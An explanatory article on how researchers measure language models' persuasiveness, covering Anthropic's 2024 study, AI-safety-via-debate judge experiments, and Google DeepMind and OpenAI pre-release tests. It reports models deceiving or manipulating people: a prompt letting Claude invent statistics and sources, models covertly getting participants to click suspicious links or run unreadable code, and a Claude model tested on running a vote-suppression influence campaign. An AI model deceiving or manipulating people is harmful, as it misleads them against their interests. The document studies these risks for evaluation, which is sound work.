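# How AI labs measure the persuasiveness of language models on human participants

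## What a persuasion experiment measures, and the debate-judge experiments proposed before it

AI persuasion experiments measure how much a language model, the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can change what people believe or do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build such models, run some of these experiments, and government and university researchers run others. Persuasion here means any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour, whether fair or unfair. Much of the interest comes from concern about misuse. As Anthropic noted in publishing a 2024 study, a persuasive model could spread disinformation or talk people into acting against their own interests.

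### One trial and the doubts about it

In Anthropic's study, participants read a claim, for instance that governments should regulate emotional AI companions, and rated their support for it from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support). They then read an argument for the claim, about 250 words long and written by a language model, and rated the claim again. The attitude shift is the second rating minus the first, so a participant who moved from 3 to 4 had a shift of +1. Researchers call the model the persuader and the participant the persuadee. Much of the design of later experiments deals with doubts about what that +1 means.

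People may change their answer to a question within minutes even when nobody tries to persuade them, through second thoughts or inattention. Researchers therefore add a control group that gets no persuasive attempt or a weaker one. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the control participants chatted with a model through the same interface as everyone else, but about a neutral topic such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. If the persuaded group moves 10 points on a 100-point scale and the control group moves 2, the persuasive effect is 8 points.

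Comparing the two groups' opinions measures persuasion only if the groups start out alike. If participants could choose which chatbot to talk to, the persuasive one might attract people who already leaned towards its position. Instead, a computer assigns participants at random, and in a large sample the differences between people even out across the groups. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) relies on this when it defines the effect as the difference between the two groups' average opinions afterwards.

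Participants may guess what the researchers hope to see and change their ratings to please them, a possibility Anthropic raised about its own results. Neither method rules this out. Subtracting the control group's shift doesn't remove this part of the effect, because participants who chat about recycling get no hint of which way the researchers want their ratings to move.

An effect of 8 points is also hard to interpret without a comparison. The usual comparison is a human baseline, the effect that human persuaders achieve on the same task. This baseline depends a good deal on who the persuaders are, since a crowd worker and a professional campaigner would set very different baselines.

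The 250-word argument in the example is a static message, which stays the same however the reader reacts. In a conversation, she can object and the model can reply. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* compares the two formats among adults in the United Kingdom. Conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and with the later GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. Experiments with static messages probably understate how persuasive a chatbot can be, but they are convenient because every reader sees the same text.

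Participants often come from crowd-work sites such as Prolific, where people do short online tasks for pay. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) paid participants $4.50 for about 15 minutes. At that rate, researchers can afford samples of thousands. Some workers rush, so researchers drop those who fail a comprehension check or read implausibly fast. But researchers who set these rules after seeing the data can, without meaning to, choose the ones that give the more exciting result. To guard against this, many preregister their studies. Before collecting data, they deposit a dated plan with their hypotheses, exclusion rules and analyses, so readers can see which tests were planned.

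Last comes the arithmetic of chance. Suppose 400 people shift by 10 points on average, and their individual shifts have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they scatter) of 20. The standard error, the typical distance between such an average and the true one, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people:

20 / √400 = 1 point

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 8 to 12. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true average. Halving the standard error takes four times as many participants.

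A difference between two averages is less certain than either average alone. Suppose a model's arguments shift 400 people by an average of 10 points, human arguments shift another 400 by 8, and each average has a standard error of 1 point. The standard error of the difference is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4, so the 95% interval for the model's lead runs from roughly −0.8 to 4.8. Because that interval includes zero, researchers would report no statistically significant difference. This doesn't show that the two are equally persuasive, since the model could be nearly five points ahead. Error bars on charts don't always show 95% intervals. Anthropic's extended one standard error each way, which made them about half as long as 95% intervals would have been.

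### Debate and its dependence on the judge

Five years before Anthropic's study, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, argued that AI safety needed people who knew how to run experiments of this sort. Their purpose was different from Anthropic's. They were concerned with alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do reliably what people want. One common approach is to ask people which of a system's answers are better and to train the system on their replies. This fails when people cannot tell which answers are better. People can judge some things they cannot do themselves. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving said that he was bad at gymnastics but could recognise a graceful flip. Other answers look fine but have a flaw that only an expert, or a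 stronger machine, would spot. Methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that the human supervisor cannot check unaided are called scalable oversight.

Debate is one such method, and *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules. Two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each system only for winning.

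Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska, the other proposes Bali, and the judge initially likes the sound of Bali. The Alaska side objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the Bali side replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The debaters have not listed every consideration about either place, but if both are good, each has picked the strongest objection available, and the judge needs to settle only the last point raised. This depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

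A mathematical example shows how a weak judge might check a strong debater. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, which the judge cannot count. The debater must also say how many fall in each half of the range, and if the total is false, at least one of those two counts must be false too. The opponent points to a half with a false count, and they repeat the step inside it. After about thirty halvings a single number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues proved more generally that with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

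The proof, however, assumes that the judge is a reliable algorithm. The only experiment with results in the 2018 paper also used an algorithm as the judge, an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% when an honest and a lying debater chose the pixels. Neither result shows whether a person would judge as well. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion, which is called belief bias. If a debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, that belief may be very hard to change.

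Irving and Askell described debate as an amplifier. A judge who drops a prejudice once a debater points it out will reach better verdicts than she could have alone, but if she enjoys hearing the prejudice confirmed, debaters will confirm it because that wins. They cite a field experiment in which employers received otherwise identical résumés under white-sounding and African American-sounding names, and the name significantly changed the chance of a reply. In a debate over such a résumé, a debater could warn the judge that the name might bias her, or use the name to make the candidate look worse.

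If the amplifier picture is right, debate would work with judges above some threshold of ability and fail with judges below it. Askell called this the positive amplification threshold in a 2018 talk in London. She and Irving conceded that it was only an intuition, and that there might be a wide middle zone or a different threshold for every question. They also did not know whether ordinary people fall above or below it.

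### People in the place of machines

Testing human judges required debates, and in 2019 no language model could sustain one. Irving and Askell proposed having people play the AI roles, with two human debaters arguing before a human judge. Designers of computer interfaces have long used a similar method, the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine, though in the proposed experiment the substitution would not be secret. The experiment would involve no machine learning. They argued that its lessons would outlast any particular system because humans would not change as the algorithms might.

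The proposed debate design is in some ways stricter than that of a persuasion study. The experimenters must know the true answer to score the judge's verdict. The false answer must be plausible, or the honest debater could win just because the other answer was obviously wrong. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge needs a few facts she can check. The honest debater must not win through "tells" such as a nervous voice or a long pause, which an AI system would not have. In one version, two experts agree on an answer in their own field, a coin flip decides which of them has to lie, and a layperson reads the transcript and says who told the truth.

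Small trials at OpenAI showed how easily a debate experiment can go wrong. In one game, two players argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. The honest player usually won. But a judge could invalidate the test by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, because inventing details quickly is hard for a human liar but might be easy for a machine. In a debate on theoretical computer science, the judge misunderstood the question early on. Irving, the honest debater, didn't notice the mistake and so never corrected it, and the judge picked the liar. The team let the judge ask questions throughout the next debate, and every judge who read it identified the honest debater. The team treated these trials as illustrations rather than data.

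A deeper problem is that the experiment is supposed to show how judges fare against the best possible arguments, including the best possible lies, but most experts have little practice at lying about their subject. An honest debater might win only because the opponent lies poorly. Irving and Askell listed this among their concerns and suggested training the debaters and keeping the ones who won most, which would take considerable time and money.

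To address these problems, Irving and Askell wanted social scientists with experience in human cognition, behaviour and ethics, and in designing rigorous experiments. They named experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science and social psychology as likely fields. These researchers would find out how well untrained people judge, whether a good judge in one subject is good in another, and whether training or teamwork helps. Their model was Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting, which had identified amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals, and Irving and Askell hoped for similar "superjudges". They thought training a very advanced system might eventually take thousands or tens of thousands of people. In March 2019 Irving told the Future of Life Institute that no one on the OpenAI project had experience running human experiments of this kind.

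In *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), the announcement published with the paper on 19 February, OpenAI said it was starting this research and wanted to hire social scientists to work on it full time. Several of its researchers had already helped to organise a workshop at Stanford University's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, and the group continued to meet.

### Attitude shift and judge accuracy

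Experiments with debate judges followed, from small debates over physics puzzles in 2020, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes, to a study with 507 people in 2026. Like persuasion studies, they use random assignment, control conditions and crowd workers, but they score a different outcome. A persuasion study records how far the persuadee moved towards the persuader's side, so it counts a success when a skilled liar talks someone out of a correct answer. A judge study would count the same result as an error, because it records judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge ends with the correct answer. Because the answer was known, Liu and colleagues could offer their judges an extra $0.50 for naming the real culprit in a detective story. On a contested policy question, such as the regulation of AI companions, there may be no agreed correct answer to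 score or reward.

A little algebra connects the two scores. Let p be the percentage of people who answer a question correctly with no persuader present. A persuader arguing for the truth raises that to p + a, and the same persuader arguing for a falsehood lowers it to p − b. If it argues each way half the time, average accuracy is

½(p + a) + ½(p − b) = p + (a − b)/2

so accuracy changes by (a − b)/2. The average movement towards whichever side the persuader took, which is what a persuasion study looks for, is (a + b)/2.

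If a = b = 20 and accuracy starts at p = 50, then 70% of people answer correctly after hearing the case for the truth, and 30% after hearing the case for the falsehood. The persuader has moved answers by 20 percentage points each time, a very strong effect, but average accuracy is still 50%. If a = 30 and b = 10, the persuasive effect is again 20 points, but average accuracy rises by 10 points. If a = 10 and b = 30, the effect is the same and accuracy falls by 10 points. A persuasive effect of 20 points therefore does not show whether a model makes people's answers more accurate, less accurate or neither.

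The result depends on the even split. A persuader that argued for the truth nine times in ten, with a = b = 20, would raise accuracy by 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16 points, so persuasive advice is not a problem when the adviser is known to be honest. An even split represents a supervisor who has no idea whether the adviser is honest, which is close to the situation that scalable oversight is meant for. Debate aims to make a larger than b by having an opponent argue against every false claim.

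*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges in a setup close to the even split. Their accuracy changed little after they heard from a single AI adviser, which was assigned sometimes the true answer and sometimes the false one (51.25% before, 48.75% after). A debate between two AI systems raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%.

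Belief ratings can show the same pattern, although they also capture shifts that wouldn't change a person's verdict, such as a move from 55 to 80 on a 100-point scale. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false, so the model was nearly always on the side of the truth when it argued against a theory. Belief fell by 12.9 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 11.9 when it argued in favour. By the formulas above, the average persuasive effect was 12.4 points and the net movement towards the truth was 0.5 points.

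In a further experiment, they instructed the model to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against the theories, but it now raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for them. The average persuasive effect dropped to 7.8 points, and the net movement towards the truth rose to 3.2.

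## Written arguments rated before and after reading: Anthropic's 2024 study

Esin Durmus and five colleagues at Anthropic published the study with the 1-to-7 ratings, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, on 9 April 2024. They wanted to know whether each new generation of models is more persuasive than the last, and how the models compare with human writers.

### Topics, writers and prompts

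People tend to have settled views on long-debated questions, and even a good argument may hardly move them. The team therefore chose 28 newer or less familiar policy topics, such as online content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a supporting and an opposing claim for each, 56 in all. One claim supported allowing the sale of lab-grown meat, and another opposed making police officers wear body cameras. Using less familiar topics makes a shift in views easier to detect, but the size of the shift may not carry over to more familiar disputes. Axios' *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024) pointed out that the study, released in an election year, left open how chatbots would affect the most contentious debates.

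For the human arguments, the team randomly assigned three participants to each claim and asked each to write about 250 words defending it. The writers could use any style. They knew that other participants would evaluate their work and that the most persuasive author would earn a bonus.

Five versions of Claude wrote the other arguments. Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku belonged to Anthropic's smaller, cheaper class of models, and Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus to its larger, more capable class. Opus was the company's best model at the time. Each model wrote arguments for every claim under four prompts. One prompt asked for a compelling case that would win over someone undecided or opposed. Another asked the model to play an expert persuasive writer who mixes appeals to emotion, logic and credibility. A third asked for convincing logical reasoning. The fourth, which Anthropic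 labelled "Deceptive", allowed the model to make up facts, statistics and sources. A model's overall score is its average across all four prompts.

Three people read each argument, and the team averaged their attitude shifts. The readers did not know when a model had written the argument, according to a reanalysis of the data, *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024). This kept their opinions of AI from affecting the scores, as can happen when arguments are labeled. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people generally found the same arguments less persuasive under an AI label than under a human one.

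A control group read arguments Claude 2 had written against facts that nobody seriously disputes, such as that water freezes at 0°C at normal atmospheric pressure.

### Which arguments moved readers

Within each model class, every new generation scored higher than the one before. Of the five models, Claude 3 Opus scored highest and Claude Instant 1.2 lowest. The human writers scored higher than Opus, but the difference was not statistically significant. The control group's ratings hardly changed.

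Anthropic found that most readers either kept their first rating or raised it by one point. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) reused the data in *Persuasion Index*. They excluded readers who had started with extreme views and counted the rest as persuaded if their rating rose by more than one point. Their accuracy figures imply that about a third of the remaining readers met that standard.

The Deceptive prompt produced the most persuasive arguments overall. Logical reasoning and evidence, even inaccurate evidence, did better than rhetorical and emotional language, and Anthropic suggested that readers may accept such information without checking it. Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments fit this finding, since GPT-4o became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories once it had to use accurate arguments. But Anthropic's prompt allowed the model to make things up without requiring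 it to, so the prompt's score doesn't show how many of the arguments contained false statements or whether those statements were what persuaded readers.

The trend across generations rests on only a few comparisons, with one step up between the two smaller models and two among the three larger ones. If all five models were equally persuasive, chance alone would rank each newer model above the older ones in its group 1/2 × 1/6 of the time, or once in twelve. This calculation leaves out the sizes of the gaps, which Anthropic also tested. The cause of the trend is less clear. Anthropic described models as becoming more persuasive "as models get larger and more capable", but successive generations also differ in their training data and methods, and later experiments tried to separate these from size.

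Durmus and colleagues also tested whether models could replace human raters. They had models rate claims before and after reading arguments, as the participants had done, but the models' scores did not correlate well with the human ones. Anthropic suggested that a model may favour arguments it wrote itself, agree too readily with whatever it reads, or lack the social understanding needed to judge persuasion. Two years later, Gong and colleagues had GPT-4o predict whether Anthropic's arguments had persuaded their readers. It answered yes nearly every time and was right in only 33% of cases. They used a minimal prompt and a model that was already old, so a newer one might do better.

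### The number of ratings behind each score

Anthropic reported 3,832 participants, but the precision of each score depends on how many ratings went into it. With 56 claims, four prompts and three readers per argument, each model should have 56 × 4 × 3 = 672 ratings. With three human writers per claim, the human arguments should have 56 × 3 × 3 = 504. In the data Anthropic released, Carrasco-Farré found 672 ratings for Claude 3 Opus, 522 for the human writers and 57 for the control. The human total is 18 higher than expected, which would be six extra arguments with three readers each. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) gives 3,939 ratings for the whole dataset, which equals the sum of 672 for each of five models, 522 for the human writers and 57 for the control. This is only slightly more than the number of participants, so the typical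 reader rated one argument.

To see how noisy the scores are, suppose that individual shifts have a standard deviation of 1 point, which is plausible when most people move by zero or one. Dividing by the square root of the number of ratings gives these standard errors:

| Score | Arguments | Ratings | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One argument | 1 | 3 | 0.58 |
| One model with one prompt | 56 | 168 | 0.08 |
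| One model, all four prompts | 224 | 672 | 0.04 |
| Human writers | 174 | 522 | 0.04 |
| Control | 19 | 57 | 0.13 |

If the true standard deviation is 1.5, every figure in the last column is 50% larger. The figures for groups of arguments are also somewhat optimistic, because they are calculated as if all ratings were independent. Three people who read the same weak argument will tend to change their ratings less than three people who read different arguments.

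A single argument's score is therefore close to useless. Anthropic printed two arguments for regulating emotional AI companions and noted that readers had found them equally persuasive. Opus's argument was about unhealthy dependence and social withdrawal, and the human writer's was about the artificial stimulation of hormones involved in attachment. With three readers each, the standard error of the difference is √(0.58² + 0.58²), or about 0.8 points, and the 95% interval extends about 1.6 points either way. Most people move by zero or one point on this scale, so the tie is very weak evidence that the two arguments are equally persuasive.

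Group averages are much more precise. The standard error of the difference between Opus and the human writers is about 0.06 points, so the 95% confidence interval is the measured difference plus or minus about 0.12 points.

### Whether Claude 3 Opus matched the human writers

Anthropic wrote that Opus was "roughly as persuasive as humans". The statistics don't support the stronger claim in the Axios headline, which dropped the "roughly", or Carrasco-Farré's premise that models and people are equally persuasive.

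Anthropic compared every pair of sources with a t-test, which gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two sources were equally persuasive. If human writers were truly ahead by 0.1 points, a test with a standard error of 0.06 would miss the difference more than half the time. Anthropic also corrected for the number of comparisons, since five models and one group of human writers make 15 pairs, and a few of those might look different by chance. The correction reduces the risk of claiming a difference that doesn't exist, but it also makes real differences harder to detect, so it doesn't help support a claim that the sources are equal.

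An equivalence test would suit that claim better. The researchers would choose in advance the largest gap they consider too small to matter, say 0.2 points, and call the two sources equivalent only if the whole confidence interval lay between −0.2 and 0.2. With an interval extending 0.12 points on each side of the measured gap, any gap below 0.08 points would pass. Anthropic released the ratings, so other researchers can run this test.

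Even if the study had shown that the models and humans were equally persuasive, that result would apply only to these writers, who were not experts in persuasion. Anthropic acknowledged that experts might be more persuasive than both the models and the study's writers. As it noted, this would not undermine the trend from one model to the next, because the trend compares the models only with one another. Later experiments tested skilled persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that newer AI systems were more persuasive than them in live conversation.

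Researchers had reported near-human persuasiveness for GPT-3, a much older OpenAI model. Hui Bai and colleagues (2023) ran three preregistered experiments with 4,836 people on issues such as an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax. Carrasco-Farré recounts that GPT-3's messages moved opinions about as much as messages from people. Josh Goldstein and colleagues (2024) took six articles from covert, state-aligned propaganda campaigns, had GPT-3 write counterparts, and tested both on 8,221 US adults. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, GPT-3's articles were slightly less persuasive than the originals, but about as persuasive once a person had adjusted the prompts or picked the better articles.

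GPT-3 matched human writers in these studies, so it is surprising that Claude Instant 1.2, a later model, trailed them in Anthropic's. A likely explanation is that the human baselines differ. Bai's team used more divisive issues, Goldstein's compared the model with real propaganda, and Anthropic's writers were competing for a bonus. The same model could therefore match human writers in one study but not in another. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies of this kind and found no consistent difference between models and people, with results that varied widely between studies. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an independent comparison of 24 models which, like Anthropic's study, did not find Opus significantly more persuasive than human-written messages.

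Averaging the four prompts can also make a model look less persuasive than it is with its best prompt. If three prompts shifted readers by 0.8 points each and the fourth by 1.2, the average would be 0.9, and the model would appear less persuasive than human writers who shifted readers by 1.0. But anyone who wanted to persuade people would use the fourth prompt. Anthropic used several prompts because different models might do best under different ones, and it published the results for each prompt as well as the average. Taking only the best prompt would overstate the model's persuasiveness, because with 168 ratings per prompt, the highest of four equally good prompts would beat their average by about 0.08 points by chance. A fair test would pick the best prompt using one set of readers and measure its effect on another.

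The average also mixes different kinds of influence. A quarter of each model's arguments came from a prompt that permitted deceit. Deceit is a common means of manipulation, which is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. A reader worried about misuse would want the score for that prompt alone, while a reader interested in how well Claude argues honestly would want it excluded.

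Anthropic acknowledged that some readers may have exaggerated their shifts to please the researchers. It also mentioned a bias in the opposite direction, anchoring, which is the tendency to stay close to one's first rating. The study didn't measure the strength of either bias. Both should affect readers of human and model arguments in much the same way, though, so the ranking of the sources is more trustworthy than the size of the shifts.

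The control group's near-zero shift doesn't show that participants had little wish to please the researchers. A reader who knows that water freezes at 0°C has no reason to reconsider, and she would feel foolish changing her answer to please a researcher. She may have been unsure about AI companions from the start, so she could easily raise that rating by a point for the same reason. A better control would have had people rate the same 56 claims twice with an unrelated text in between, though even that would not have measured the wish to please.

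Anthropic also acknowledged that the study covered only English-language arguments on topics relevant mainly to the United States, did not test people and models writing together, and ended with the second rating. The company thought a single argument on such a topic was unlikely to change what people do.

### Reanalyses of the arguments

Even if Opus and the human writers were similarly persuasive, they may have persuaded readers in different ways. Carrasco-Farré compared their wording. Opus's arguments averaged 13.3 on the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which uses sentence and word length to estimate how many years of US schooling a reader needs, while the human ones averaged 12.2. Opus also used a more varied vocabulary and more words with moral content, about 12 per argument against 10. The emotional tone was almost identical. The word "suffering" appeared 111 times in Opus's arguments and 9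 times in the human ones, while "love" appeared 9 times in Opus's and 30 times in the human ones.

Every word count in Carrasco-Farré's paper is a multiple of three, probably because the released data lists each argument three times, once for each reader, and the analysis included all three copies. The 672 rows for Opus contain only 224 different texts, and the copies add no information about how Opus writes, so the standard errors should be about √3, or 1.7, times as large. The differences in reading level, vocabulary and overall moral language would still be statistically significant after that correction. Some finer differences, such as Opus's greater use of words about care, probably would not.

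The comparison also leaves out the readers' ratings, so it cannot show which of these differences, if any, made an argument persuasive. Gong and colleagues did use the ratings. They scored each argument on 55 features of its language, including statistics, appeals to authority and signs of urgency, and trained a simple statistical model to predict which arguments had persuaded their readers. When the model labeled an argument persuasive, it was right 36% of the time, compared with about 33% for picking at random. Appeals to authority and credibility were the clearest predictor in Anthropic's data, but a weak one. The features may be too crude, since they miss irony, for example, and the overall structure of an argument. A reader's rating also probably depends at least as much on what they already thought as on the 250 words they read.

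### Anthropic's later persuasion research

In April 2024 Anthropic said it was already studying multi-turn persuasion, in which the model and the participant exchange several messages. Axios reported that the company regarded the first study as the start of a long line of research. Anthropic does not appear to have published the multi-turn study.

Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, borrowed from Anthropic's list of topics and had 33 people both read static arguments and debate GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. In one version, the model both drew on the participant's personal details and invented statistics to suit, an idea that came partly from the success of the Deceptive prompt. This version had a 51% chance of moving a participant in the intended direction, compared with 32% for a static argument by a human writer. With only 33 trials of each kind, a gap of that size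 could be due to chance. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people and found the Claude models the most persuasive.

Anthropic's next widely noticed experiment on human participants came in October 2026 and concerned decisions at work. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused what. Alex Tamkin had also co-written the 2024 study. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the trial tested the common assumption that an expert who hands work to an AI agent still makes the decisions that matter.

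The participants spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, estimating how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative. Along the way they faced four choices, each between two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). At the end they recommended either expanding the programme or closing it. The participants did not know that a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each of the five decisions. The German news article *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

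On the four analytical choices, participants took the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. About 86% chose an option when the agent favoured it and about 14% when the agent favoured the alternative, an effect of 72 percentage points. For the final recommendation, the effect was 17 points and not statistically significant. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

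The 72-point effect is much larger than the shifts measured in 2024, but the two experiments measured different things. A busy analyst may accept a suggestion between two reasonable options without being convinced that it is the better one, and Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether their participants were persuaded or just went along. Everyone in the trial worked with the agent, so it has no human baseline, and an analyst might defer just as readily to a confident colleague. KIberblick reports that the team preregistered its analysis plan after the first 17 participants had begun, although an effect this large is hard to explain by a convenient choice of analysis.

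Much of Anthropic's other recent work on influence examines what its models write without measuring changes in people's attitudes. The Decoder reported that one study searched about 1.5 million conversations from a single week in December 2025 for signs that Claude was weakening users' control over their own beliefs and decisions. The study observed ordinary use, without random assignment. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic introduced a set of multi-turn conversations about elections and counted how often the model's replies failed or were borderline. The company also tested whether an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could run influence campaigns by itself, including one to discourage people from voting. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes how a version of the model with reduced training against harmful behaviour worked on a simulated social media platform with moderators and opponents.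 The platform had no real voters, so the test measured the model's ability to run such a campaign but not its effect on anyone's beliefs.

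## Games and rankings used to test models before release, at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Anthropic's 2024 study compared successive generations of models. A company about to release a model more urgently needs to know whether that model is persuasive enough to do serious harm. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both tested new models for this, alongside tests of hacking ability and knowledge about biological weapons. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the first Gemini models, described such tests as an early warning system.

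A company needs the results before launch, so it may have to test an unfinished model. OpenAI ran its human tests of o3-mini, released in January 2025, on a near-final version and judged that the results would hold for the finished one. OpenAI also wants to know the most a model could do if someone misused it, so the safety report released with the model, the *o3-mini System Card* (2025), includes results for versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It treats every score as a lower bound on what the model can do. Someone also has to decide what score would be too high.

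### Google DeepMind's tests with human participants

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) describes Google DeepMind's methods. The company later used the same kind of tests on Gemma 2 27B, a model that anyone can download, and *Gemma 2* (2024) reports the results alongside those of three Gemini models. The participants came from Prolific.

One test measured how much people liked the model. The participant and the model played two friends catching up after a long time apart, and the participant then rated statements such as "I felt a personal connection with the chatbot". In a sample of 100 people, 80% agreed with that statement about Gemma 2, compared with 65% for Gemini 1.0 Pro, 69% for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 82% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. If 100 people rated each model, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about 12 points, so Gemma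 2's lead is reasonably secure only over Gemini 1.0 Pro. Trustworthiness ratings ranged only from 63% to 69%. Google DeepMind regards rapport as a key part of persuasion, but people can enjoy a conversation without changing their minds.

In another test, participants expected a chatbot that would help them learn new things, but the model secretly tried to get them to click a suspicious link, find the email address of a paper's first author, or run unreadable code in their browser. The table shows how many did so.

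| Model | Clicked the link | Found the address | Ran the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 18% | 18% | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36% | 12% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34% | 9% | 11% |

Gemini 1.0 Pro ranked first on the link-clicking task and last on the other two, so either the tasks require different skills or much of the variation is noise. Google DeepMind thought people probably complied because they trusted a study on Prolific. No control group received the same request without persuasion, so it is unknown how many of the 34% of participants who clicked Gemma 2's link would have done so anyway.

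The donation test did have a control group. All participants learned that they would receive a £20 bonus and could give part of it to charity. The control group then chose how much to give, while the others first talked with a model that tried to persuade them to give as much as possible. Average donations in the five groups ranged from £2.61 to £4.10, and Google DeepMind found no significant difference between Gemma 2, the Gemini models and the control.

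The differences between the groups were fairly close to statistical significance. The 95% intervals are ±£0.70 for the lowest average and ±£0.90 for the highest, so the interval for the £1.49 gap between them is ±√(0.70² + 0.90²), or about ±£1.14. A test of that pair alone would have found a significant difference. But five groups make ten pairs, and a gap this large would appear in at least one of them nearly one time in ten even if the groups were truly alike. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) summarises Google's Gemini tests as showing donations of about £4, against £2.50 from people who had no conversation. An extra £1.50 per person would matter to a charity, and a larger sample could have shown whether the difference was real.

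The last test measured how far participants' factual beliefs moved towards the true answer and, separately, towards a false one. Human persuaders moved participants by 20 points (±13) towards the correct answer and by 23 points (±14) towards the wrong one, so they misled people about as easily as they informed them. Gemma 2 was significantly weaker than the humans at arguing for the wrong answer. This result is more useful than a rapport score for deciding whether to release a model, because it bears directly on whether the model can deceive people. This is also the only one of the four comparisons that includes human persuaders, although the wide margins on their results make them an imprecise baseline.

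### OpenAI's four grades

OpenAI tied its tests to a written scale. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) listed persuasion as one of four categories of catastrophic risk to track, along with cyberattacks, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, and a model's ability to act on its own. The grades for persuasion were as follows:

| Grade | What the model's content can match or achieve |
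|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article |
| Medium | Typical human persuasion, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a talk with an ordinary person |
| High | The influence of what OpenAI called "a country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Getting almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest |

After safety measures, OpenAI could release a model graded Medium or below. It could go on developing one graded High, but not release it.

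OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is usually rare because it takes a lot of human effort, as in a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, but that a model can produce content as persuasive as its abilities allow at almost no cost. A model therefore only had to match an ordinary op-ed to be rated Medium, since it would give a campaign or a scammer the equivalent of a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce.

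The lower grades are easy to test against a human baseline, because researchers can collect op-eds and compare a model's articles with them. High is much harder to test for, because researchers can't recruit a sample of people who have changed the mind of a whole country. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative. Over the next 14 months, it graded GPT-4o, o3-mini, GPT-4.5 and deep research, its tool for writing long reports from web sources, as Medium. The gap between an op-ed and a national leader is so wide that a model could improve a good deal without changing its grade.

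### The GPT-4o experiments

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes two experiments that measured people's opinions. In one, participants read articles by GPT-4o or chatted with it in writing about political topics, including abortion, the minimum wage and immigration. OpenAI compared the effects with those of articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive than the professionals overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. Under thresholds that OpenAI had preregistered, the text version narrowly qualified as Medium risk.

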